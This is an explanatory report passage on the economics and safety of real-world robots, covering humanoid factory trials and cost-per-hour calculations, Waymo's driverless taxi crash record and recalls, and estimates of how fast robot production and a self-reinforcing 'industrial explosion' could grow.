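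Xiaomi's humanoids kept up with a car line, but they made a lot of mistakes. Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* describes two of them fitting nuts at the company's Beijing plant, where a new car leaves the line every 76 seconds. They succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours. If they made one attempt per car, they failed on four or five cars an hour. Xiaomi's president compared them to interns. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the success rate rose to 98% by July. However, the robots spent the eight-hour shift sorting parts, so the two rates may be for different jobs.

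In Erlangen, Germany, Siemens tested the HMND 01, a humanoid on wheels from the British company Humanoid. The robot moved 60 totes (plastic carrying boxes) an hour, ran for more than eight hours, and picked and placed the totes successfully over 90% of the time. At that pace, a 90% success rate would mean six or seven failed attempts an hour. Siemens was not a neutral customer, because it sells software for connecting such robots to a factory. It did not say how many totes a worker moves in an hour.

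The robot was faster in at least one reported case. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics that cuts screw threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part and the robot took "as little as 12.9 seconds". At that speed, the robot would produce 40% more parts an hour. But this compares the robot's best time with what appears to be the worker's usual time, and Xinhua gives no average, failure rate or length of run. The parts are also rigid and identical, which makes the job unusually easy for a machine.

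PIABOT also says that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics plant, or one task every 12.6 seconds. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the count. If it is right, the true failure rate for that job is probably below about 0.13%, compared with 2% to 10% in the other trials.

| Robot and site | Task | Pace | Success rate | Running time | Who supplied the figures |
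|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal | About 150 s a cycle on average; target 84 s | Target over 99%; no result published | Over 1,250 hours | Robot maker |
| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sorting parts into order | Slower than workers; no number | Not published | Not published | BMW |
| HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | Moving totes | 60 an hour; no worker figure | Over 90% | Over 8 hours | Siemens |
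| Walker S2, several plants | Stacking boxes, checking quality | 30–50% of a worker's output | Not published | Not published | Robot maker |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading bearing parts | 35–40 s; worker about 15 s | Over 98% | About 1,000 hours | Industry columnist |
| Xiaomi humanoids, Beijing | Fitting nuts to cars | Within the line's 76 s | 90.2% | 3 hours | Xiaomi |
| G2, seat-belt line | Tapping holes | 12.9 s at best; worker about 18 s | Not published | Not published | State news agency |

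The table has no column for interventions because none of these companies has published a count. Figure's target was zero per shift, but a buyer can't tell from a target how many people the robots would need around them.

### What an hour of human work costs when a robot does it

The number of people standing by matters because their wages are part of the robot's cost. Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 and lasts 18,000 working hours, or four and a half years of two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year. That is $5.56 an hour. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6 an hour to each, for a total of $11.56.

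At 40% of human speed, the robot takes two and a half hours to do what a person does in one, so it costs about $28.90 to have the robot do an hour's worth of human work. If the worker costs $30 an hour, the employer saves about a dollar for each hour of work replaced.

In general, with price *P*, working life *L* in hours, supervisor's wage *W*, *n* robots per supervisor and speed *s* relative to a worker:

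cost of one human hour of work = (P/L + W/n) / s

The next table keeps the price, working life and wage the same and varies the other two.

| Robot's speed | 1 robot per supervisor | 5 robots | 10 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $118.50 | $38.50 | $28.50 | $23.50 |
| 40% | $88.90 | $28.90 | $21.40 | $17.60 |
| 50% | $71.10 | $23.10 | $17.10 | $14.10 |
| 80% | $44.40 | $14.40 | $10.70 | $8.80 |
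| 100% | $35.60 | $11.60 | $8.60 | $7.10 |

Once one person can look after five robots, doubling the robots' speed saves more than doubling the number per supervisor, because a faster robot spreads the whole hourly cost over more work and supervision is only about half of that cost. Raising speed from 40% to 80% halves the cost per human hour to $14.40, while going from five robots per supervisor to ten lowers it only to $21.40. At 40% speed, a robot that needed no supervision would still cost $13.90 per human hour.

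But if every robot needs its own supervisor, the work would cost $35.60 even at full human speed, which is more than the worker's wage. An employer has to reduce the robots' need for supervision first, and can then gain a lot from extra speed.

The trials allow a rough estimate of how many robots one person could look after. If each intervention in Tommoro's test took 30 seconds, a person looking after four robots would be busy for nearly 90% of the hour. Each of ZhaoFeng's robots can make about 96 attempts an hour, so at a 98% success rate each would fail about twice. If a person could fix each failure in a minute, ten robots would need about 20 minutes of help an hour.

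The assumed price is too high for China and about right for Europe. Centrum.cz cites a consultancy's estimate of 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns for a complete system, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) gives an average price of about $29,600 for humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. At that price, the cost of the hour of work falls from $28.90 to $19.10. Doubling the robot's speed at the original price would reduce it further. American factories cannot easily buy the cheaper machines because the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of Chinese humanoids in July 2026.

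Low wages weaken the case for robots. If the worker and the supervisor both earned $8 an hour, the $100,000 robot would cost $17.90 per human hour, more than twice the worker's wage. The $29,600 robot would cost $8.10 and roughly break even.

The 18,000-hour lifetime may be too high. The Spartanburg trial lasted 1,250 hours, and no company in these trials reports a humanoid that has run for close to 18,000. If the robot wore out after 5,000 hours, the cost would rise to $65. The formula also leaves out repairs, electricity, computing and installation.

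The American company Agility Robotics gives a real price to compare with these calculations. Its two-legged robot, Digit, carries 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor belt at a South Carolina factory owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. Each trip takes about a minute. Agility puts the robot's cost at $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the factory pays $20, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. The person who used to carry the baskets is now a supervisor. The article concludes that the robot costs roughly as much as human labour, but that would be true only if Digit worked as fast as a person, and neither company has disclosed how their speeds compare. If Digit cost $25 an hour and worked half as fast, it would cost $50 to do what a person does in an hour.

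### Shipments, plans and paid work

Makers are shipping far more humanoids than these few trials would suggest. Sellers reports that the research firm IDC estimates they shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025. Chinese manufacturers built about 95% of them.

Most of these machines do not work in factories. IDC estimates that about 70% of the 2026 shipments went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or about 7,500 robots, went into what IDC calls real-world work, up from about 16%, or 3,000 robots, in 2025. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites a McKinsey consultant who put the number of humanoids working in factories at only about 200. The two estimates may cover different dates and kinds of work, so the number of factory robots is quite uncertain.

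Sources differ even on basic counts. For 2025, Ngo cites the research firm Omdia's count of 13,318 shipments, well below IDC's figure. Ngo also says that UBTech delivered 1,000 factory humanoids that year, while MERICS's *UBTech* says the company made 500.

Digit has one of the longest records of paid work. It has operated for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. It has also moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, though Sellers notes that this is a small volume for a large distribution centre. Its maker, Agility, reported net sales of only $1.8 million in a filing before its planned stock market listing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

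The largest deployments are still only planned. The robot maker Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in Schaeffler's plants by 2032, starting with box handling and testing at two German sites from December 2026. TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* adds that Schaeffler will supply more than half of the joint actuators for Humanoid's wheeled robots. Schaeffler therefore benefits if humanoids sell well elsewhere, even if those in its own plants save little money.

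GXO's plan for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, depends on trials that begin in 2027. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the robots must first meet agreed standards of productivity and safety. Agility has a contract for 1,000 robots, but the contract's value depends on milestones and Agility has not named the customer, according to GeekWire.

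The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in factories or supply chains by 2028, according to Sellers. That forecast is compatible with the announcements, because one or two very large customers could account for thousands of robots.

### Why companies buy slow robots

Many robot buyers say they cannot find enough workers. Lou Lingtong is general manager of Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots handle fabric in garment factories. He told Xinhua that these factories "can't recruit enough people or persuade them to stay", and that far more garment workers leave each year than robots replace. Lou has a commercial interest in this claim, but carmakers also say they struggle to keep people in basic jobs such as sorting parts, according to Vanguardia.

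If a job would otherwise stay empty, a robot at 40% of human speed adds output instead of replacing a faster worker. The employer still has to consider whether higher pay or better conditions would fill the job, because a "shortage" sometimes just means the wage is too low. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, but Aitu sells the robot, and the estimate covers only a narrow set of tasks.

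A slow robot can also make up some of the difference by working longer. At 40% of human speed, a robot does in 20 hours what a worker does in an eight-hour shift. The Walker S2 can change its own batteries, which in theory makes such hours possible. ZhaoFeng is exploring whether robots could calibrate workstations outside normal hours, which would free up two to three more hours a day for production.

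Fear of competitors also gives a company a reason to experiment with humanoids early, even if it expects to lose money at first. Tam told the Financial Times that if Tesla used humanoids on its production lines, a rival such as the Chinese carmaker BYD might worry about falling behind.

Robot makers want recordings from real factories, much as Ken Goldberg recommended. City News Service reports that only data from the production line, with its stains and misplaced parts, can raise success rates above 98%. The Chinese government supports this kind of training and wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Jacobs notes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that most deployments in China are state-funded pilots and concept tests.

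Agility charges customers about $500,000 to try Digit in their own operations. That would pay for 25,000 hours of work at Schaeffler's entry-level wage, or more than twelve years of full-time employment. Customers are paying for experience and perhaps an early place in the queue, so their orders are weak evidence that humanoids already save money.

### When a fixed arm is the better choice

A fixed arm can complete a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, while the humanoids at ZhaoFeng take 35 to 40, so matching one arm would require nearly four humanoids. Where the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times a day, the arm is almost certainly the better buy because it is faster and has no legs or fingers that can break.

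A humanoid's speed matters especially beside expensive equipment. If a machine could take a new part every 15 seconds but gets one only every 37 seconds, the plant loses more than half of that machine's output. The formula above does not count this loss. A slow humanoid is much better suited to jobs that can get ahead of the line or fall a little behind it, such as filling trolleys, than to feeding a fast machine.

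A robot arm is less attractive when the work keeps changing. City News Service explains that small and medium-sized firms often switch products, and an arm set up for one part needs changes before it can handle the next. ZhaoFeng's humanoids, by contrast, handle more than ten types of parts at 15 workstations. Old buildings also make arms less attractive, because many car plants have aisles, shelves and working heights designed for people, and rebuilding them can cost more than the robot.

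A company that needs flexibility may still not need a humanoid. At Hyundai's factory in Georgia, self-driving carts have largely replaced forklifts, and flat wheeled robots slide under finished cars and carry them to testing. The Siemens robot worked without legs. Sterling Anderson, a General Motors executive, doubts that legs are necessary, according to *BMW ve diğer otomotiv devleri insansı robotları fabrikalarda test ediyor*.

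Experts disagree about whether sorting parts, the job that BMW has given to Figure 03, requires a humanoid. Figure argues that fixed automation cannot do it, because parts arrive shifted, turned or partly hidden, and the robot also has to walk and pull a heavy cart. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate such work, and compared humanoids to a million-dollar solution for a hundred-dollar problem. A camera-guided arm beside the containers and a self-driving cart might do the same job. To settle the matter, BMW would have to publish the cost per correctly sorted part for both arrangements, including the wages of the people who step in when something goes wrong.

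## Driverless taxis: a robot that works without a human operator

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so it is a better test of whether a robot can do a whole job alone than a humanoid on a factory line, which usually has someone nearby to free it when it gets stuck. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On city streets, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are. But they have also driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses, so whether they drive better than humans depends on which mistakes we count and which humans we compare them with.

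### How the car perceives, predicts and plans

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software compares sensor measurements with a detailed map Waymo made beforehand to work out where the car is, and labels the objects around it. It then predicts where each road user might go next. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van, for example, will probably swerve around it but may stop. The software then compares possible paths for the car and picks one that obeys the traffic rules and stays clear of everywhere other road users are likely to go. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

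On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The SUV blocked the car's sensors, so the software could not predict the child's movements until very late. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, braking cut it to about an eighth. The child had minor injuries.

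Waymo claims that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child harder. But the crash happened near an elementary school, with a crossing guard and other children nearby, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into whether the car was cautious enough.

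Perception and planning can fail separately. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they drove into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes the recall notice, which says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. In an earlier recall the fault was more clearly in planning. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the cars detected standing water and slowed down but did not always stop.

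### Where the car can work

Waymo's cars drive without human supervision, but only on roads and in weather the company has approved in advance. Waymo has to map each area and, in California, get permits. In November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Nine months later, Waymo expanded its service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

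Weather also limits driverless taxis. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. None of the cities in its crash data gets much snow, so Denver, where it opened to the public in September, should be a harder test.

Waymo has had the most trouble with freeways. It began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026, resumed them in July and paused them again in November (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Without freeways, some trips take longer and cost more.

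### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

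To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided the number of police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles such vehicles drive in the same counties. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymos drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

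| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human benchmark. The correction for unreported injuries is probably the least reliable part, but it does not change the result much. Without it, the human total would fall from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

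The largest part of the difference is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, largely because a careful driver can still be hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it had usually been too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place.

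Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies, which is an obvious reason for suspicion, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash reports are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, also did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that a person would probably have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. Counting only crashes of that kind, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

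The IIHS injury result is close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than the human benchmark in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

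### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Human drivers in the United States have had 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). For simplicity, suppose the rate is one death per 100 million miles. A robot fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths in 300 million miles, with a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of having none. So 300 million miles without a death would be reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the fleet was safer. The same level of evidence would require about 474 million miles if there were one death, 630 million if there were two, and 1.05 billion if there were five.

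Even a much safer fleet will probably have some deaths. The next table shows how far a fleet would have to drive for a roughly 80% chance of passing this test.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 630 million |
| 50% | About 2 billion |
| 20% | About 14 billion |

Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in nearly nine years and 14 billion in about 70. A bigger fleet would reach those totals sooner, but Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the early miles become weaker evidence about the current version.

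Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. He would be included in a count of deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, but probably not in a count of deaths caused by Waymo's driving. Either rule can work if researchers also apply it to human drivers.

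Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. The best indirect evidence is its count of crashes involving serious injury or death, which was three against an expected 58. A fleet with that record is unlikely to kill more people than human drivers on the same streets.

### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes the drunk, tired and distracted drivers on a city's streets, so it is the right one for judging whether Waymo makes those streets safer. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would rather know how the Waymo compares with professional drivers, but Waymo says the public data for that comparison are lacking. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, thinks driverless cars should meet a higher standard than people do.

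Very little of Waymo's advantage comes from driving newer cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. The Verge Today (2026) reports Waymo's reply that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury, empty seats can't be the main explanation for the drop in injury crashes.

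In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, so the fleet drives almost two miles to move someone one mile. Compared with people driving themselves, an 82% reduction per mile driven therefore shrinks to about 64% per mile travelled with a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, so the comparison with them would change less.

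The choice of roads is a more serious weakness. Waymo leaves freeways out because its cars have driven relatively few miles there, but regulators have lately been most worried about freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

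Waymo correctly replied that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well. But a car moving at speed among road workers is dangerous even when it misses them, and crash counts don't include near misses.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out some actual crashes. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The second rule matches the way police count vehicles, so it is fair to both sides in principle. But if driverless cars typically err by stopping where nobody expects it, the rule may hide more of Waymo's mistakes than of human drivers'.

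Cars that run the same software can make the same mistakes. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) describes two Waymos in Phoenix hitting the same truck within minutes of each other. Waymo can update its software quickly, and it sent every affected car an interim update on the day of the flooding incident that led to its recall, but an update may not work. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), though Waymo had reported no collisions.

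### The people who remain

When the software cannot interpret a scene, the car contacts a remote assistant for more information. The car continues to drive itself, unlike the teleoperated robots in factories and laboratories. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice.

As with humanoids, the cost depends on how many machines one person can cover. An assistant who earns $30 an hour adds $3 an hour to the cost of each car when covering ten cars, and 60 cents when covering 50.

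A taxi driver also cleans the seats, refuels the car and notices when something rattles. Without a driver, cleaners and technicians do these jobs, usually at a depot where the cars charge. Waymo still puts specialists behind the wheel to test freeway driving. Police officers and firefighters in San Francisco have occasionally had to deal with its stuck cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026), so the city can bear part of the cost of an intervention.

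Taxi unions have warned that driverless cars will put drivers out of work. In March 2026, about 3,000 Waymos were completing 500,000 paid rides a week, or 167 per car. If a full-time driver completes two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, the fleet did the work of roughly 6,250 drivers, or about two per car. This estimate doesn't measure lost jobs, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves. Drivers who keep working may also lose income through fewer or cheaper fares. Any loss of work or income would be concentrated in a few cities, so it could easily go unnoticed in national figures on drivers' pay.

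### From the first rides to 4,488 cars

Waymo took 11 years to get from its start as a Google project to a public driverless service. Expansion was slow after that too.

| Date | Scale |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| 2020 | Public driverless rides begin in Phoenix |
| February 2023 | First million driverless miles |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| May 2024 | 50,000 rides a week |
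| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 rides a week |
| November 2026 | 4,488 cars |

The mileage comes from Waymo (2023), and the ride figures come from Liberal.gr and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). The fleet count comes from Rivers (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that the two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals, covered every car.

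Waymo's rides grew fivefold in each of the first two intervals after May 2023, then only doubled in the next 11 months. Waymo now operates in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), but its 500,000 weekly rides equal only about half an hour of business for Uber, whose human drivers complete more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide. To match Uber's present volume, Waymo would have to double its rides a little more than eight times. That would take about four years if rides doubled every six months, the average pace since May 2023, and nearly eight years if they doubled every 11 months, the more recent pace.

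Waymo reportedly aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It had 4,488 at the end of November, so it would have to add about 3,500 in a month to meet the 2026 target.

Building cars is only part of the delay. California regulators suspended Waymo's expansion for up to 120 days in 2024, and each new kind of road or weather has exposed errors that the company then had to fix. Waymo still kept finding cities to expand into, which fits Binder's adoption premise that nobody can keep useful robots out everywhere for long. But adoption can take many years, even for a robot that already does the central part of the job more safely than people. Robots on private sites might spread faster because they would not need permission to use public roads, though their owners would still have to find and fix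 the errors specific to each site.

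## How fast robots could multiply if they built one another

If robots could do all the work in robot factories, and in the mines, steel mills and power stations that supply them, the number of robots could grow without any extra people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar call this loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, an "industrial explosion". They and Binder estimate that it could double physical output about once a year, whereas doubling now takes a few decades. People would first have to build a great many robots the ordinary way to start the loop.

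### What ordinary factories could make by 2030

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, ask how quickly companies with human staff could expand robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They start from production in 2025 and set aside robots that build robots.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 |
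|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend seems to have continued into 2026, since IDC's shipment estimates for 2025 and the first half of 2026 fit a doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière still distrust the trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

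To see what a surge in demand might do, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases in which a war suddenly made a product urgent. American fighter plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War shock and 2.8-fold after it, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. They use 1.4 to 2.2 as their range. This leaves out the extremes in their list, American synthetic rubber (4.65) and small drones during the war in Ukraine (about 1.2), so the range is partly a matter of judgement.

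They then suppose that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. The surge would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be 44 to 170 times higher, or roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

Denain and Rivière's estimate from factories and parts is lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Much of the first year after the surge would therefore go into building capacity.

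Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. Denain and Rivière estimate from the staffing of battery and car plants that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run it. That may be far too few, because Agility's humanoid factory plans to have 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, and at that density 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people. Larger factories would presumably need fewer people per robot, but nobody has yet run a larger one for humanoids.

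Denain and Rivière conclude that after such a surge, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures depend on robots becoming good enough by the end of 2027 to cause the surge, and the factory trials give little reason to expect that.

### Gears, screws and magnets

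The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, both for joints that carry heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a robot. That is still about 30 times as many humanoids as were made in 2025.

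McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* ranks the risks differently, with more concern about strain-wave gears, which are compact enough for wrists and similar joints, and planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong push. Few companies make either part, and new suppliers take a long time to qualify. Denain and Rivière estimate a higher ceiling for both because they start from current output, while McKinsey considers how hard it would be to expand production.

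Neither obstacle looks permanent. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and manufacturers can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 under existing plans and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Dexterous hands would use up some of that gain. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in its hands, and if other companies did the same, each humanoid could need three times as many reducers.

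Magnets are a different kind of risk because China dominates the supply. McKinsey reports that China has about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing, and that changes to its export licences have already disrupted the market. McKinsey also estimates that the parts for one humanoid currently cost $30,000 to $150,000. Binder's $30,000 robot is therefore at the bottom of the range, which doesn't include assembly.

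### Two quick estimates of a doubling time

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long a doubling would take if robots could do all the work and AI could direct them cheaply.

One estimate of the doubling time compares what factories produce each year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note mistakenly gives billions). If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. Forethought's table inverts the fraction and gives 0.48, which is the annual growth rate rather than the doubling time.

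Even 2.1 years is a little too long, because new machines would start making further machines before then. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693 / 0.48 = 1.4 years, and slightly more after allowing for wear. Forethought's less rigorous estimate is a year or less. It assumes that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of robot labour and, mostly as a guess, that AI management could make factories two to four times as productive.

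The other estimate starts from the robot's payback time. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, the payback time is 100,000 / 240,000 of a year, or five months.

That is too short for a doubling time, as Forethought recognises. The $100,000 covers rent on a share of an existing factory, but a growing robot population would need new factories. Spreading a factory's cost over one year instead of ten multiplies that part of the price by ten. Also, no one can yet build a complex factory in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management then brings it back to about one year.

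The starting point would be much worse at the speeds measured in factory trials. A robot working the same hours at 40% of a worker's pace would earn $48,000 a year and take 2.1 years to pay for itself, even if it never needed help.

Binder's six-week payback shows even more clearly why the two measures differ. A robot that has earned $30,000 can buy another robot only if somebody has the steel, gears and factory space to make it. Its earnings would also fall as robots multiplied and competed for the same work. At $3 an hour instead of $30, payback would take nearly 14 months.

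Forethought and Binder both estimate about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Binder was one of the two people who suggested the factory comparison to Forethought.

### The growth rate of an economy with one product

Binder sets out a more careful calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series he published in 2026. He works out the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

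The idea is easiest to see in an imaginary economy with a single product, which serves as both raw material and machine. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up as materials, *k* the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *δ* the share of capital that wears out each year. Then:

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

Suppose this economy makes $100 billion of output a year with $80 billion of capital. Production uses up $50 billion as materials, and 10% of the capital, or $8 billion, wears out. That leaves $42 billion for new capital, so the economy grows at 42 / 80 = 0.525 a year and doubles in 0.693 / 0.525 = 1.3 years.

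The same numbers also show why growth today is so much slower. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If the imaginary economy reinvests only a fifth of the $50 billion left after materials, it has $10 billion, of which $8 billion goes to replacing worn-out capital. The remaining $2 billion makes the capital stock grow by 2.5%, an ordinary growth rate. Robots that could staff the new factories would remove this reason for reinvesting so little.

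### Several industries at once

A real machine factory depends on mines and power stations, which need capital too. Suppose a machinery industry uses 40 cents of materials and holds 50 cents of capital for each dollar of machines it makes. Taken alone, it seems able to grow at 0.6/0.5 − 0.1 = 1.1 a year.

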